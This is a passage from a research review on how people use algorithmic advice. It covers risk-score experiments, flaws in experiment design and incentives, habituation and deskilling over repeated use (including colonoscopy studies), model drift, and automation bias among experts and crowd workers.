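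Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. (The review of 72 experiments lists it under 2021, when a journal published it.) They recruited 2,685 people online in the United States and analysed the 2,140 who finished and passed their quality checks. Of these, 1,040 were in a setting about pretrial detention and 1,100 in one about government home improvement loans. Both settings involve competing goals, since detention restricts liberty and the loans are meant to support low-income households. The tutorial explained these goals, but the researchers did not assign weights to them.

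Within each setting, Green and Chen randomly varied whether participants saw a risk score, shown as a percentage with no recommendation, and whether they made decisions or estimated risks. Three quarters of participants made 30 yes-or-no decisions each, and the rest each estimated the risk for 40 people. No one did both, because asking for a risk estimate might itself make people think more about risk. Instead, Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for the risk that the deciders perceived.

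| | No score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants: average risk estimate | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Defendants: detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |
| Loan applicants: average risk estimate | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Loan applicants: rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |

In the loan setting, the score made applicants seem much safer and made risk estimates more accurate, but participants rejected about as many applicants as before. At a perceived risk of 30%, the estimated chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. Using simulations, Green and Chen estimated that the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only the risk estimates. The simulated rate was 23.2% when they also included the change in how participants weighed risk, so they attribute the difference of 8.3 percentage points to greater caution.

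In the pretrial setting, the score made participants respond more sharply to risk. It lowered the chance of detention by about 6 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by about 9 points at 60%. The simulations suggest that this shift reduced detention overall but widened the gap between Black and white defendants by 1.9 points. The score also made decisions more accurate, so measuring only accuracy would have shown an improvement.

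Participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

The loan result may have a simpler explanation. Everyone received $3, but only the people estimating risks could earn up to $1 more for accuracy. The people making loan decisions may therefore have paid less attention to the score. If so, their own risk estimates would have stayed closer to 38.5%, and they would have rejected about as many loans even if they weighed risk exactly as before. The pretrial result is harder to explain this way because the score did change detention decisions. Green and Chen rule out the possibility that the score only made people more confident in their estimates.

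Their participants were also not officials, although they cite evidence that judges and financial professionals share many of the same biases. In a partial parallel from the field, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. This is consistent with scores mattering most at the extremes, but it doesn't show that caseworkers gave less weight to other concerns.

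### Predicting re-arrest and sentencing a person

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) studied the gap between prediction and decision in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*. They asked laypeople recruited online to predict whether convicted offenders would be rearrested within three years. The profiles came from Pennsylvania records on 117,464 offenders, of whom 41.9% were rearrested. Participants gave a probability and a yes-or-no prediction for each person. Some saw the risk score from the start, and others saw it only after giving a provisional answer.

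Participants often predicted re-arrest for people they had given well under a 50% chance of it. Someone trying only to be accurate should not do this. Perhaps participants thought that missing a future offender was worse than a false alarm, in which case they brought their own payoffs to the task. But Fogliato and colleagues note that many people struggle with probabilities, and the result fits that explanation equally well. A researcher who assumes that people predict re-arrest whenever their estimate exceeds 50% would misread many of these answers.

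After seeing the score, participants moved their probabilities substantially towards it but rarely changed their yes-or-no answers. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, risk estimates also moved and decisions did not. Fogliato's participants were only making predictions, so estimates can apparently change without changing yes-or-no answers even when there is no competing goal. The two tasks differ too much for this to settle whether the loan participants had become more cautious, but it is a reason to be less confident that they had.

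The most direct evidence on omitted payoffs comes from real sentences analyzed by Fogliato and colleagues, who found that judges' decisions to incarcerate seemed to depend on the gravity of the crime as well as the likelihood of re-arrest. A judge may jail someone who is unlikely to reoffend because the crime was serious, and an experiment scored on re-arrest would count that as a mistake. The study doesn't show that risk scores change how much weight judges give to gravity, because the participants in its experiment never sentenced anyone.

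### When a study can blame human bias

In the lending example, the participant who approves the applicant at 20% and the officer who refuses can both be right, because they have different payoffs. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that many experiments do not tell participants enough to make any decision clearly right. Their argument runs as follows:

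1. Researchers should judge a decision by what the person knew when making it. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast says rain is likely has not decided badly if the day stays dry.
2. The best decision depends on how likely each outcome is, given everything the person has seen, and on how much each combination of decision and outcome is worth.
3. If participants are missing either of these, they have to guess. Different people will guess differently, so they will be solving different problems.
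4. A gap between their decisions and the researchers' standard may then come from those guesses. Researchers can therefore attribute lost performance to human bias only if a perfectly rational person with the same information could have worked out the best decision.

Telling participants how accurate the AI is usually does not give them enough information to make good decisions. Suppose they learn that the AI catches 80% of defaulters, wrongly flags 20% of repayers and is therefore right 80% of the time. If half of all applicants default, a flagged applicant has an 80% chance of defaulting. If only 10% default, then out of 1,000 applicants the AI flags 80 defaulters and 180 repayers, so a flagged applicant has a 31% chance of defaulting. A participant who wants to be accurate should refuse a flagged applicant in the first case and approve one in the second, but needs to know how common defaults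 are to tell which case applies.

When the problem is fully specified, researchers can look for the source of a loss. A loan officer might start with the wrong idea of how common defaults are (prior loss), misread the chart of the AI's confidence (receiver loss), or read it correctly but adjust her estimate too little (updating loss). She might also correctly estimate the risk at 20% and still approve the loan, even though she knows that a default costs nine times what a repayment earns (optimisation loss). Misunderstanding the instructions could also cause any of these errors, so a test for one of them also partly tests whether people understood the task.

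Hullman and colleagues then sampled 46 studies published between 2018 and 2021 from the inventory by Lai and colleagues. Seven measured only perceptions or matters of taste, such as opinions of music recommendations. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Of these 39, seven gave participants enough information in every condition and three did so in only some conditions, for a total of 10 (26%). An earlier experiment that Green and Chen reported in *Disparate Interactions* is one of the seven that did so in every condition.

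Of the remaining 29 studies, 25 failed the standard and four did not report enough detail to classify. Hullman and colleagues write that "at best" over 70% of studies fell short, but that figure counts the four unclear studies as failures. Counting only the 25 clear failures gives 64%. Two authors split the studies between them and discussed difficult cases, so one person classified many of the studies alone. They published their classification of every study, so readers can check it.

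The published table also shows that only 7 of the 39 studies analysed decisions with the same scoring rule they had used to pay participants, and only four of those also gave participants enough information in every condition. The standard is lenient because the coders accepted flat pay as a clear scoring rule, even though every decision then earns the same and none is better than another. One of the seven studies paid this way.

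A study can also meet the standard and still omit the payoffs of deployment. Researchers could tell participants how common defaults are, pay them for each accurate decision, and show convincingly that some decided badly given that payment. But this would be weak evidence of whether they would have decided badly for a bank that loses 9 on each default.

### Objections to the standard

Hullman and colleagues use the rational decision as a benchmark because, without one, researchers have no basis for calling a decision a mistake. In reply to the complaint that this is unfair because people aren't perfectly rational, they say they do not expect rational behaviour.

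Researchers might also think that participants can use their own knowledge, such as which flights tend to run late. According to Hullman and colleagues, a study that relies on this knowledge also tests whether participants' beliefs happen to match the researchers' data, and people with other reasonable beliefs would score badly. They suggest collecting participants' own predictions and treating the task as a choice between the human's prediction and the AI's. This works best when a prediction can sum up what the person knows. It would be harder to apply to an officer who has just learned something decisive in an interview, since researchers would need to know how often such facts indicate the correct answer.

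A more serious objection is that vague instructions may be realistic. Nobody gives a voter or a judge a scoring rule, and people bring their own values to such decisions. Hullman and colleagues answer that people do not automatically bring these values into an experiment. A voter may value being a good citizen, but an online participant choosing whether to "vote" in a simulated election has no such motive. With vague instructions, differences between participants may come from confusion about the task rather than from their values. Researchers who want to study people's values should describe participants' decisions without grading them. They could also measure the values first and then give them to new participants as a scoring rule.

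This reply seems right about grading, but it doesn't solve the judge's problem. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whom they cite, uses "value collapse" to describe how a clear target can narrow what people care about. If researchers told participants that one unneeded detention was as bad as two missed hearings, they could grade every decision, but they would no longer learn how people balance liberty against risk.

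Hullman and colleagues also accept that a randomised experiment can show that AI advice changed decisions even if participants had no scoring rule. Green and Chen can therefore claim that the risk score changed people's decisions. But whether those decisions were worse also depends on how much a loan or a person's liberty is worth.

### What participants earn

Some critics doubt that payment matters much to participants. Hullman and colleagues respond that their argument concerns what researchers can conclude, and would hold even if payment had no effect on behaviour. Payment may have little effect because participants gain little by studying the AI's advice carefully.

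*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed crowd workers' pay in 97 papers on human-AI decisions. Crowd workers do paid tasks on sites such as Prolific. The search for papers ended in November 2023, and many of the papers came from the same inventory that Hullman and colleagues sampled. Of the 97 papers, 83 mentioned a base payment, 52 mentioned a bonus and 47 mentioned both. Eight did not mention pay. Researchers usually did not explain why they chose the amounts, although a few cited the minimum wage, a website's guidelines or a pilot study.

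Most bonuses depended on performance, and accuracy was the most common measure. But the rules varied, and they can encourage different behaviour:

- One study paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. This raises the stakes, but it treats both kinds of error alike, so a participant should still choose the more likely outcome. To reproduce the bank's 10% threshold, researchers would have to deduct nine times as much for approving a defaulter as they paid for approving a repayer.
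- Another paid $5 to anyone with an accuracy above 65%. In the invented loan study, a participant could earn this by always following the AI, and would have no financial reason to look for its mistakes.
- In a few studies chance affected who received a bonus. For example, researchers picked one prediction at random and paid $1 if it was correct.

Only five papers discussed how the researchers explained payment to participants. In one, researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive a $2 bonus for thorough work, but everyone received it. Participants who misunderstand how they will be paid, or whom researchers mislead about it, respond to a different scoring rule from the one in the paper.

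There is little evidence on whether pay changes results. Although 36 papers described using incentives for a particular purpose, mostly to make the study more realistic, only 12 discussed how pay might have affected their findings. The few that deliberately varied pay reported different results. One found that rewards affected over-reliance, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect people's trust in a model, at least within the small range it tested. These two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different tasks and measured different things. Neither shows how a loan officer would act with their job at stake.

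Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers decide what behaviour they want to encourage, test the payment in a pilot and ask participants whether it motivated them. They apply this to a trip-planning experiment that paid £0.20 for each accurate answer. Paying more for correct answers when the AI was wrong would have discouraged participants from blindly following it. Kaur and colleagues decided against this because the experiment was meant to measure how people naturally rely on AI, and the change would have rewarded the behaviour under study.

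## What changes with repeated use

How people naturally rely on AI advice may also depend on how long they have been getting it. A participant who judges 30 loan applications in one sitting has barely got used to the AI when the session ends, while a loan officer may see its flags every working day for years. Over that time, her behaviour could change in several ways:

- Automation bias could grow. She finds that the flags are usually right, reads the files less closely and accepts wrong advice that she would once have caught.
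- She could develop alert fatigue. After too many false alarms, she starts dismissing flags, including correct ones.
- Her reliance could become better calibrated, as she learns which flags deserve trust.
- Her unaided skill could decline because she practises less (deskilling), or improve because she learns from the advice (upskilling).

Early experience with an algorithm may strongly affect how people use it later. Wang and Baiocchi, in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite research in which early mistakes made people sceptical of an algorithm and less willing to use it later. Two officers with the same software could therefore develop different habits if they saw different cases in their first week.

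### How many trials look for change

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions and found that 51 of them (18.6%) examined how behaviour changed with repeated exposure. They used Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, to find and screen 5,000 sources published between January 2023 and June 2026. Eligible trials compared people making yes-or-no decisions or numerical judgements with and without an algorithm's help. Each person had to make at least two decisions and have the final say. Elicit then extracted details from 289 papers. Wang checked the details by hand and excluded 43 papers, leaving 246 that contained the 274 trials.

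A study counted among the 51 only if its researchers explicitly measured how the effect of advice varied with exposure, or whether the effect lasted after people lost the advice. Adjusting the statistics for the tendency of one person's decisions to resemble each other was not enough, because that corrects the margin of error but doesn't show whether the person's behaviour changed.

The 18.6% figure is approximate. Wang changed Elicit's coding of this question for 36 trials, 22 of them from "no" to "yes", and nobody else checked her corrections. She and Baiocchi describe manual checks only for papers that passed Elicit's screening, so they may have missed eligible trials. Of the 274 trials, 21 were before-and-after studies without randomisation. But another 86 trials would have to be miscoded for even half of the 274 to have dealt with repeated exposure.

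The figure of 51 may overstate the evidence on long-term use. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used invented cases, and the median number of decisions per person was 28, so many of the 51 probably tracked changes over an hour or so.

### Four effects of the same advice

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects by comparing people who have reached the same point in time with different histories of advice. They define them for a single decision, but months make the idea easier to follow. Suppose a bank could observe loan officers with each of these histories in month 12:

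| History of advice | Right decisions per 100 in month 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70 |
| Gets it for the first time in month 12 | 76 |
| Has had it throughout | 68 |
| Had it until month 12, then lost it | 66 |

Each effect is a difference between two rows:

- Global effect = had it throughout − never had it = 68 − 70 = −2
- Immediate effect = first time − never had it = 76 − 70 = +6
- Habituation effect = had it throughout − first time = 68 − 76 = −8
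- Skilling effect = just lost it − never had it = 66 − 70 = −4

Adding the immediate and habituation effects cancels the "first time" row and leaves the global effect:

(first time − never) + (throughout − first time) = throughout − never

6 + (−8) = −2

A one-session study would measure a gain of about 6 points, because its participants are new to the advice. A bank that bought the AI on this evidence would eventually make worse decisions than if it had not bought it. The effect on skill matters if the software breaks down or the bank cancels its contract, because its officers would then do worse than before they used the AI.

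The bank can learn little from the global effect alone about how to fix the problem. If advice does harm at first and helps later, officers could practise on old cases before using it on real applicants. If it helps at first and the benefit fades, as in the example, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or showing advice only where it is most likely to help. They add that the bank cannot tell from the numbers why the benefit faded, and recommend interviewing people as well.

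Counting how often officers follow the advice may not reveal the problem either. Suppose that on first use, officers switch to the AI's answer in 20 of 100 cases. The AI is right in 13 of these and wrong in 7, so the officers gain 6 correct decisions. A year later, a comparison with officers who never had advice shows that the AI still changes 20 decisions in 100, but it is now right in 9 of them and wrong in 11, so the officers lose 2 correct decisions.

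### The problem with randomising case by case

In 52 of the 274 trials, researchers randomised individual decisions, so the same person decided some cases with advice and others without it. The Dane County bail trial did this with a single judge. This design prevents differences in skill between people from distorting the comparison. But receiving advice on one case may change how the person decides the next, even if the next comes without advice.

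Suppose the bank shows its officers flags for a random half of applications, and a year of this changes them as much as constant exposure would. The trial would show a gain of 2, with 68 right decisions with the flags and 66 without them. But the bank would be 2 points worse off than if it had never introduced the flags. The trial would not show this loss because the officers' unaided decisions would have deteriorated too.

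The design can be biased even if unaided skill never changes. Wang and Baiocchi model three ways in which people's agreement with an algorithm could change with repeated exposure. In the table, p is the share of cases shown with advice, a is the AI's accuracy, and b is the largest change in agreement that exposure could cause. The example uses p = 0.5, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, and the errors are for a very long trial.

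| Behaviour | What happens to agreement with the AI | Error in the estimated global effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | Rises for all advice | −(1 − p)(2a − 1)b | 6 points too low |
| Alert fatigue | Falls after wrong advice | +(1 − p)(2a − 1)(1 − a)b | 1.2 points too high |
| Better calibration | Rises for right advice, falls for wrong advice | −(1 − p)b | 10 points too low |

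In the first row, officers who always see advice would eventually agree with the AI in 20 more cases out of 100. The AI is right in 16 of these and wrong in 4, so they gain a net 12 correct decisions. In the trial they see advice only half the time, so they build up half the habit and gain 6.

In the model, growing automation bias makes the AI look less useful than it is. The model assumes that the extra agreement is spread evenly over right and wrong advice, so people gain by following an AI that is right 80% of the time. An officer who had been catching the AI's mistakes, as in the bank example, would lose by checking less. The alert fatigue model also assumes that people quickly find out when the advice was wrong, which is unrealistic for loans. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that real behaviour is probably much more complicated. But the models show that estimates can be too high or too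 low, so researchers can't tell which way to adjust them without knowing how people's behaviour changed.

### The stepped double wedge

To avoid this bias, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people to different schedules of advice. Hospitals already use "stepped wedge" trials, in which groups start a treatment at staggered times. The "double" version adds groups that stop at staggered times, as well as people who always or never receive advice. The table shows a three-month trial with 120 loan officers, with group sizes rounded from Wang and Baiocchi's formula.

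| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Advice | Advice | Advice | 22 |
| Never | None | None | None | 27 |
| Starts in month 2 | None | Advice | Advice | 19 |
| Starts in month 3 | None | None | Advice | 22 |
| Stops in month 2 | Advice | None | None | 14 |
| Stops in month 3 | Advice | Advice | None | 16 |

In month 3, the global effect is the "always" group minus the "never" group. The immediate effect is the officers who have just started minus the "never" group, and the skilling effect is the officers who have just stopped minus the "never" group. The habituation effect is the "always" group minus the officers who have just started. Officers are assigned to groups at random, so on average the groups differ only in their history of advice. Each officer is compared only with officers in other groups, so a change in her habits can't contaminate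 the other side of the comparison.

This design is less precise than a simple trial that gives half the officers advice throughout. With these group sizes, only 49 of the 120 officers contribute to the global effect in month 3, whereas the simple trial would use all 120, so the margin of error for that month would be about 1.6 times as wide. The formula gives the group sizes that minimize the worst-case error across all four effects, but some precision is still lost, and the loss grows as the trial gets longer. Each extra period also adds two groups, so a trial with 12 periods needs at least 24 people, and more if it uses the formula.

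The simpler trial is therefore better for researchers who have few participants and want only the global effect. Randomising case by case may also produce a smaller overall error in a small trial, because its estimate is biased but less noisy. In one set of simulations of growing automation bias, the double wedge needed about 175 decision-makers to have a smaller overall error than case-by-case randomisation when the largest possible change in agreement was 20 points, and about 3,678 when it was 5 points. For alert fatigue, it needed about 5,827 even at 20 points. The median trial in the review had 89 decision-makers. But case-by-case randomisation can't estimate the other three effects without strong assumptions about how behaviour changes, so even a precise estimate from a small trial may not give the bank the information it needs.

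The double wedge also assumes that decision-makers don't influence each other. If an officer warns her colleagues that the flags are unreliable, those due to start in month 3 might already be sceptical. Researchers could randomise whole branches instead, but a bank may not have enough branches to fill every group.

### Whether feedback helps people learn

If people can learn when to trust an AI, one-session studies without feedback may understate what people and AI can achieve together. Berger and colleagues tested this idea on the 74 studies they had recoded from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Only 10 told participants the correct answer after each case in at least one condition. Of these 10, only three examined how people's use of the AI changed during the experiment, and the rest reported averages over all cases.

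The table shows how the human-AI combination compared with the better of the human alone and the AI alone. Differences are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, and a negative number means the combination did worse. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals.

| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

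Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse results. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check whether the AI is reliable. The estimate for explanations combined with feedback is positive, but its interval includes zero and it is based on only 24 of the 370 comparisons. The evidence that feedback makes a difference is stronger than the evidence that it produces complementarity.

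The evidence on feedback is only correlational, because none of the 74 studies randomly varied whether participants received it. Studies that provide feedback may differ in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Berger and colleagues added other study characteristics to the analysis one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. They also examined three studies with data on individual cases and found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals.

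Berger and colleagues argue that their results may understate the benefit of feedback, because averages over a whole session include the cases people judged before they had learned anything. But laboratory feedback is much faster and more complete than what many professionals get. A loan officer might wait two years to find out whether a borrower defaulted, and she never finds out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. She could learn less from years of experience than a participant learns from 30 cases with immediate answers.

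### Unaided skill after using AI

The most discussed evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. In the later period, the date of an examination determined whether the centres used the AI.

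Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises the results. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

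A fall of this size is unlikely to be chance, but it may not be due to the AI. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so it can't separate any loss of skill from other changes between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients differing somewhat, but Zhou expects some confounding remains. Budzyń and colleagues also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so a heavier workload might explain the fall.

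In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori have since described it as hypothesis-generating. They also suggested that if using AI weakens doctors' unaided performance, the control groups in randomised trials may make AI look better than it is. The bank has the same problem when it randomises case by case. In one of the letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more benign explanation, that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to the other parts. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. They recommend scheduling regular work with the AI switched off and measuring performance with and without it separately.

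In the Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and found no loss of skill. They measured skill by counting the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
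|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. After they stopped using it, they did not do significantly better than before they had it (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34). That analysis allowed for differences between doctors but not between patients. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly in either phase.

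The trial is weaker evidence against deskilling than this suggests. The interval for the experienced doctors' odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Because everyone went through the phases in the same order, improvement with practice could also have hidden a loss of skill among the less experienced doctors.

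The two studies may also have measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might disappear once doctors work without AI again. If so, an average over 100 examinations after withdrawal could miss a dip in the first few. The skilling effect in the double wedge design measures performance immediately after withdrawal, so it is more likely to detect such a dip, but it would not show how long recovery takes.

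There is also some evidence that using AI can improve people's skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI detection later performed better colonoscopies, but their retrospective study covered only six doctors.

### When the AI changes too

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout a trial. The Norwegian researchers likewise used version 2 of their software throughout a study that ran from 2021 to 2025. Deployed systems often change within that time because developers update the model. The cases the model receives can also change, which is known as data drift.

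The four effects can help separate drift from habituation. Suppose the bank's flags added 9 right decisions per 100 when the officers first saw them. By month 12, the global effect is −2, a fall of 11 points. Habituation accounts for 8 of these. The other 3 come from the immediate effect, which has dropped from 9 to 6, perhaps because a recession has changed which borrowers default. Refresher training might recover some of the 8 points, but the bank would probably need to retrain the model to recover the 3. A trial that only followed the same officers over time would show the 11-point fall but not how much each cause contributed.

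Drift can also go unnoticed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes a sepsis model that was already in use when outside researchers tested it. It scored only 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and routine use had not revealed the problem. The model performed worse than expected, but the test doesn't prove that it used to be better. A bank could watch for a decline by running its model on cases where officers don't see its advice, as Wang and Baiocchi suggest doing during a trial, and comparing the predictions with what happened.

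An update is harder to handle because what people learned about the old model may no longer hold. Suppose officers learned that nine out of ten of the bank model's flags on seasonal workers were wrong. The bank then releases a better model, and nine out of ten of its flags on seasonal workers are right. Officers who keep overruling these flags go from being right 90% of the time to being right 10% of the time. Because defaults take months or years to appear, the officers could go on doing this for a long time.

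If the update arrived midway through a double wedge trial, officers who had advice from the start would carry over habits from the old version, while those just starting to receive advice would have none. The difference between the two groups would no longer measure habituation to a single tool, although it might help the bank decide whether to retrain its officers after an update. Large language models make habituation even harder to measure, since their answers depend on what the user types and some adapt to each user over time. Wang and Baiocchi leave for future work the case in which the person and the algorithm adapt to each other.

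## Participants, tasks and error rates in the laboratory

Most experimenters study members of the public, but a bank that wants to know how its loan officers will react to a new model would have to study loan officers. Experimenters also choose the task, how often the AI is wrong and how common the predicted outcome is, and any of these choices can change the result.

### Tasks that come from available data

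Lai and colleagues surveyed papers up to 2021, of which eleven concerned re-offending or bail and one concerned job promotions. None of the tasks they list is a hiring decision. Available data can also determine the exact question participants answer. The $50,000 threshold in the income-guessing tasks comes from a popular dataset, and Lai and colleagues call it outdated and somewhat arbitrary. The question also varied among papers on re-offending. In some, participants predicted re-arrest within two years, in others they predicted it with no time limit, and in others they gave a likelihood between 0% and 100%.

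Lai and colleagues separate tasks where the AI emulates people from tasks where it discovers patterns that people can't easily see. Recognising a horse in a photograph is an emulation task, and people do it well, so someone who overrules the AI is often right. Spotting fake hotel reviews is a discovery task, and people do little better than guessing, so someone who overrules a good model will usually be wrong. A low rate of following advice could therefore be sensible in one experiment and a mistake in another. Most of the surveyed studies used discovery tasks, but few explained the choice or how far it limited their conclusions.

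The choice of cases also affects how much people rely on AI. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. Earlier work had found that people rely on it more when a case is neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and when it involves more facts. A loan experiment that used only borderline applications would probably find more reliance than a bank would see across all its applicants. Readers usually can't check for this, because only one of the 37 studies reported how many facts its cases involved, and only one reported how clear-cut they were.

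Newer reviews suggest that tasks have not become much more realistic. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, CHI conference, 2026) argues that research on reliance "largely overlooks" realistic decision-making scenarios. The paper covers 56 studies, according to a summary on the website CHI 2026 map, but its abstract gives no count of those that lack realism, so it is hard to say how widespread the problem is. In medicine, *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) notes that many studies judge an AI tool by trust, acceptance or performance on a task close to the one the AI was trained for. It also says that designs offering clinicians a second opinion tend to fall short outside the laboratory.

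### Who takes part

Lai and colleagues found that participants were seldom experts, even though many of the tasks required expertise. Raees and Papangelis more recently reviewed 22 studies from 2018 to 2025 that measure appropriate reliance, and in 20 of them the participants were novices. The other two are in a category that combines domain experts with experienced AI users, so fewer than two may have studied professionals. In 45% of the studies, the task was not relevant to the participants' expertise, and 11 studies listed the use of laypeople or unfamiliar tasks as a limitation.

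These figures describe a narrow part of the literature. Quantitative measures of appropriate reliance work best with many people making many decisions that have known answers, which favours online experiments. Raees and Papangelis also found most of their studies at computing conferences. Ziadeh and Knoche searched for studies that evaluated AI support for data analysis and found that a larger share involved domain experts. They report 12 of 41 papers, but their table lists some papers twice. Counting each paper once gives 11 of 37, or about 30%.

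Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024), in *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment*, found 44 articles published since 2018 that tested AI support on experts in controlled conditions. Their results suggest that a human and an AI together outperform either one alone only when both are good at the task and about equally good. If that is right, experiments with novices will tend to understate the benefit of combining the two, because a novice who knows nothing about lending has little to add to a good model.

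### Whether experts follow wrong advice less

Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies that looked for automation bias. They report that nine studies found it and four did not. The count of nine is wrong, because their list of references includes one study twice, while their breakdown by type of participant covers ten different studies. Using the breakdown gives 14 studies in all:

| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Found none |
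|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, in a task in which they had no stake or knowledge | 5 | 0 |
| Domain experts, in a task unlike their work | 2 | 0 |
| Domain experts, in a task like their work | 3 (much weaker evidence) | 4 |

At first sight, this strongly supports the view that automation bias is largely a product of crowd studies. All seven studies with an unfamiliar task found the bias, and none of the seven with a familiar task found strong evidence of it. The second row also suggests that expertise alone doesn't prevent it. In one of those studies, medically trained participants labelled medical texts by topic, which was not part of their job, and they showed the bias too.

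The table supports only cautious conclusions because it gives the number of findings but not their size, and each group contains only a handful of studies. Ziadeh and Knoche did not set out to collect every study of automation bias, and three of the 14 do not appear in their own table of 37. The studies may also have measured the bias differently, since *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) describes research on the subject as "rather chaotic and unstructured", with a variety of definitions and measures.

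Their label for one of the expert studies, on Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline, is also debatable. They list it among the four that found no automation bias. But when calls were wrongly marked as needing a supervisor's approval to reject, workers investigated 57% of them, compared with about 45% of calls overall. Many of those calls probably did involve high risk, but the wrong scores may also have swayed some workers, and a table with only "found" and "not found" cannot show this.

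The groups also differed in ways other than expertise:

- **Effort.** People on crowdsourcing sites earn more by finishing quickly, and Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that they do only as much thinking as the task demands.
- **Stakes.** In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), people used AI advice more appropriately when they had more to lose, so a crowd worker might be more careful if a mistake could cost a job.
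- **Type of task.** Most of the studies that found automation bias asked for predictions about the future, such as whether someone will re-offend. These are harder than questions about the present, such as whether a patient has a disease, and people lean on the AI more when a task is hard.
- **Other information.** The Allegheny workers could check a score against the call and the county's records, but a crowd worker judging a defendant from a short profile has no independent way to notice that a score is wrong.

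An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same cases to loan officers and crowd workers, with the same pay and screen. Ziadeh and Knoche cite only one study that compared domain experts directly with crowd workers, and it was about how people interact with a large language model.

Recruiting experts also doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour. In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) had ten dental specialists diagnose mouth lesions from photographs with the help of an AI. Three had less than two years' experience and three had more than 15. The less experienced specialists were less accurate and gained more from the AI. Although the lesions were the kind the tool was built for, the specialists said the study did not resemble their work. They normally see the patient and ask about smoking,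 age and dental braces. They also said they would use such a tool only for difficult cases, whereas the study gave them one case after another.

Turchi and colleagues argue that this format may cause over-reliance. Someone who gets 30 recommendations in a row, most of them right, has good reason to stop checking, while a dentist who opens the tool once a week for a puzzling lesion is already paying attention. Their experiment did not test this, since everyone worked at the same rapid pace. It compared a screen that showed all the information at once with one that revealed it in stages, which was intended to make people think harder. The specialists instead moved further towards the AI's answer with the staged screen. Their average weight of advice (the share of the distance from their first answer to the AI's answer that they moved) was 0.14 with that screen and 0.10 with the other. With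 ten participants, a difference that small could easily be chance.

### Simulated AI and hand-picked errors

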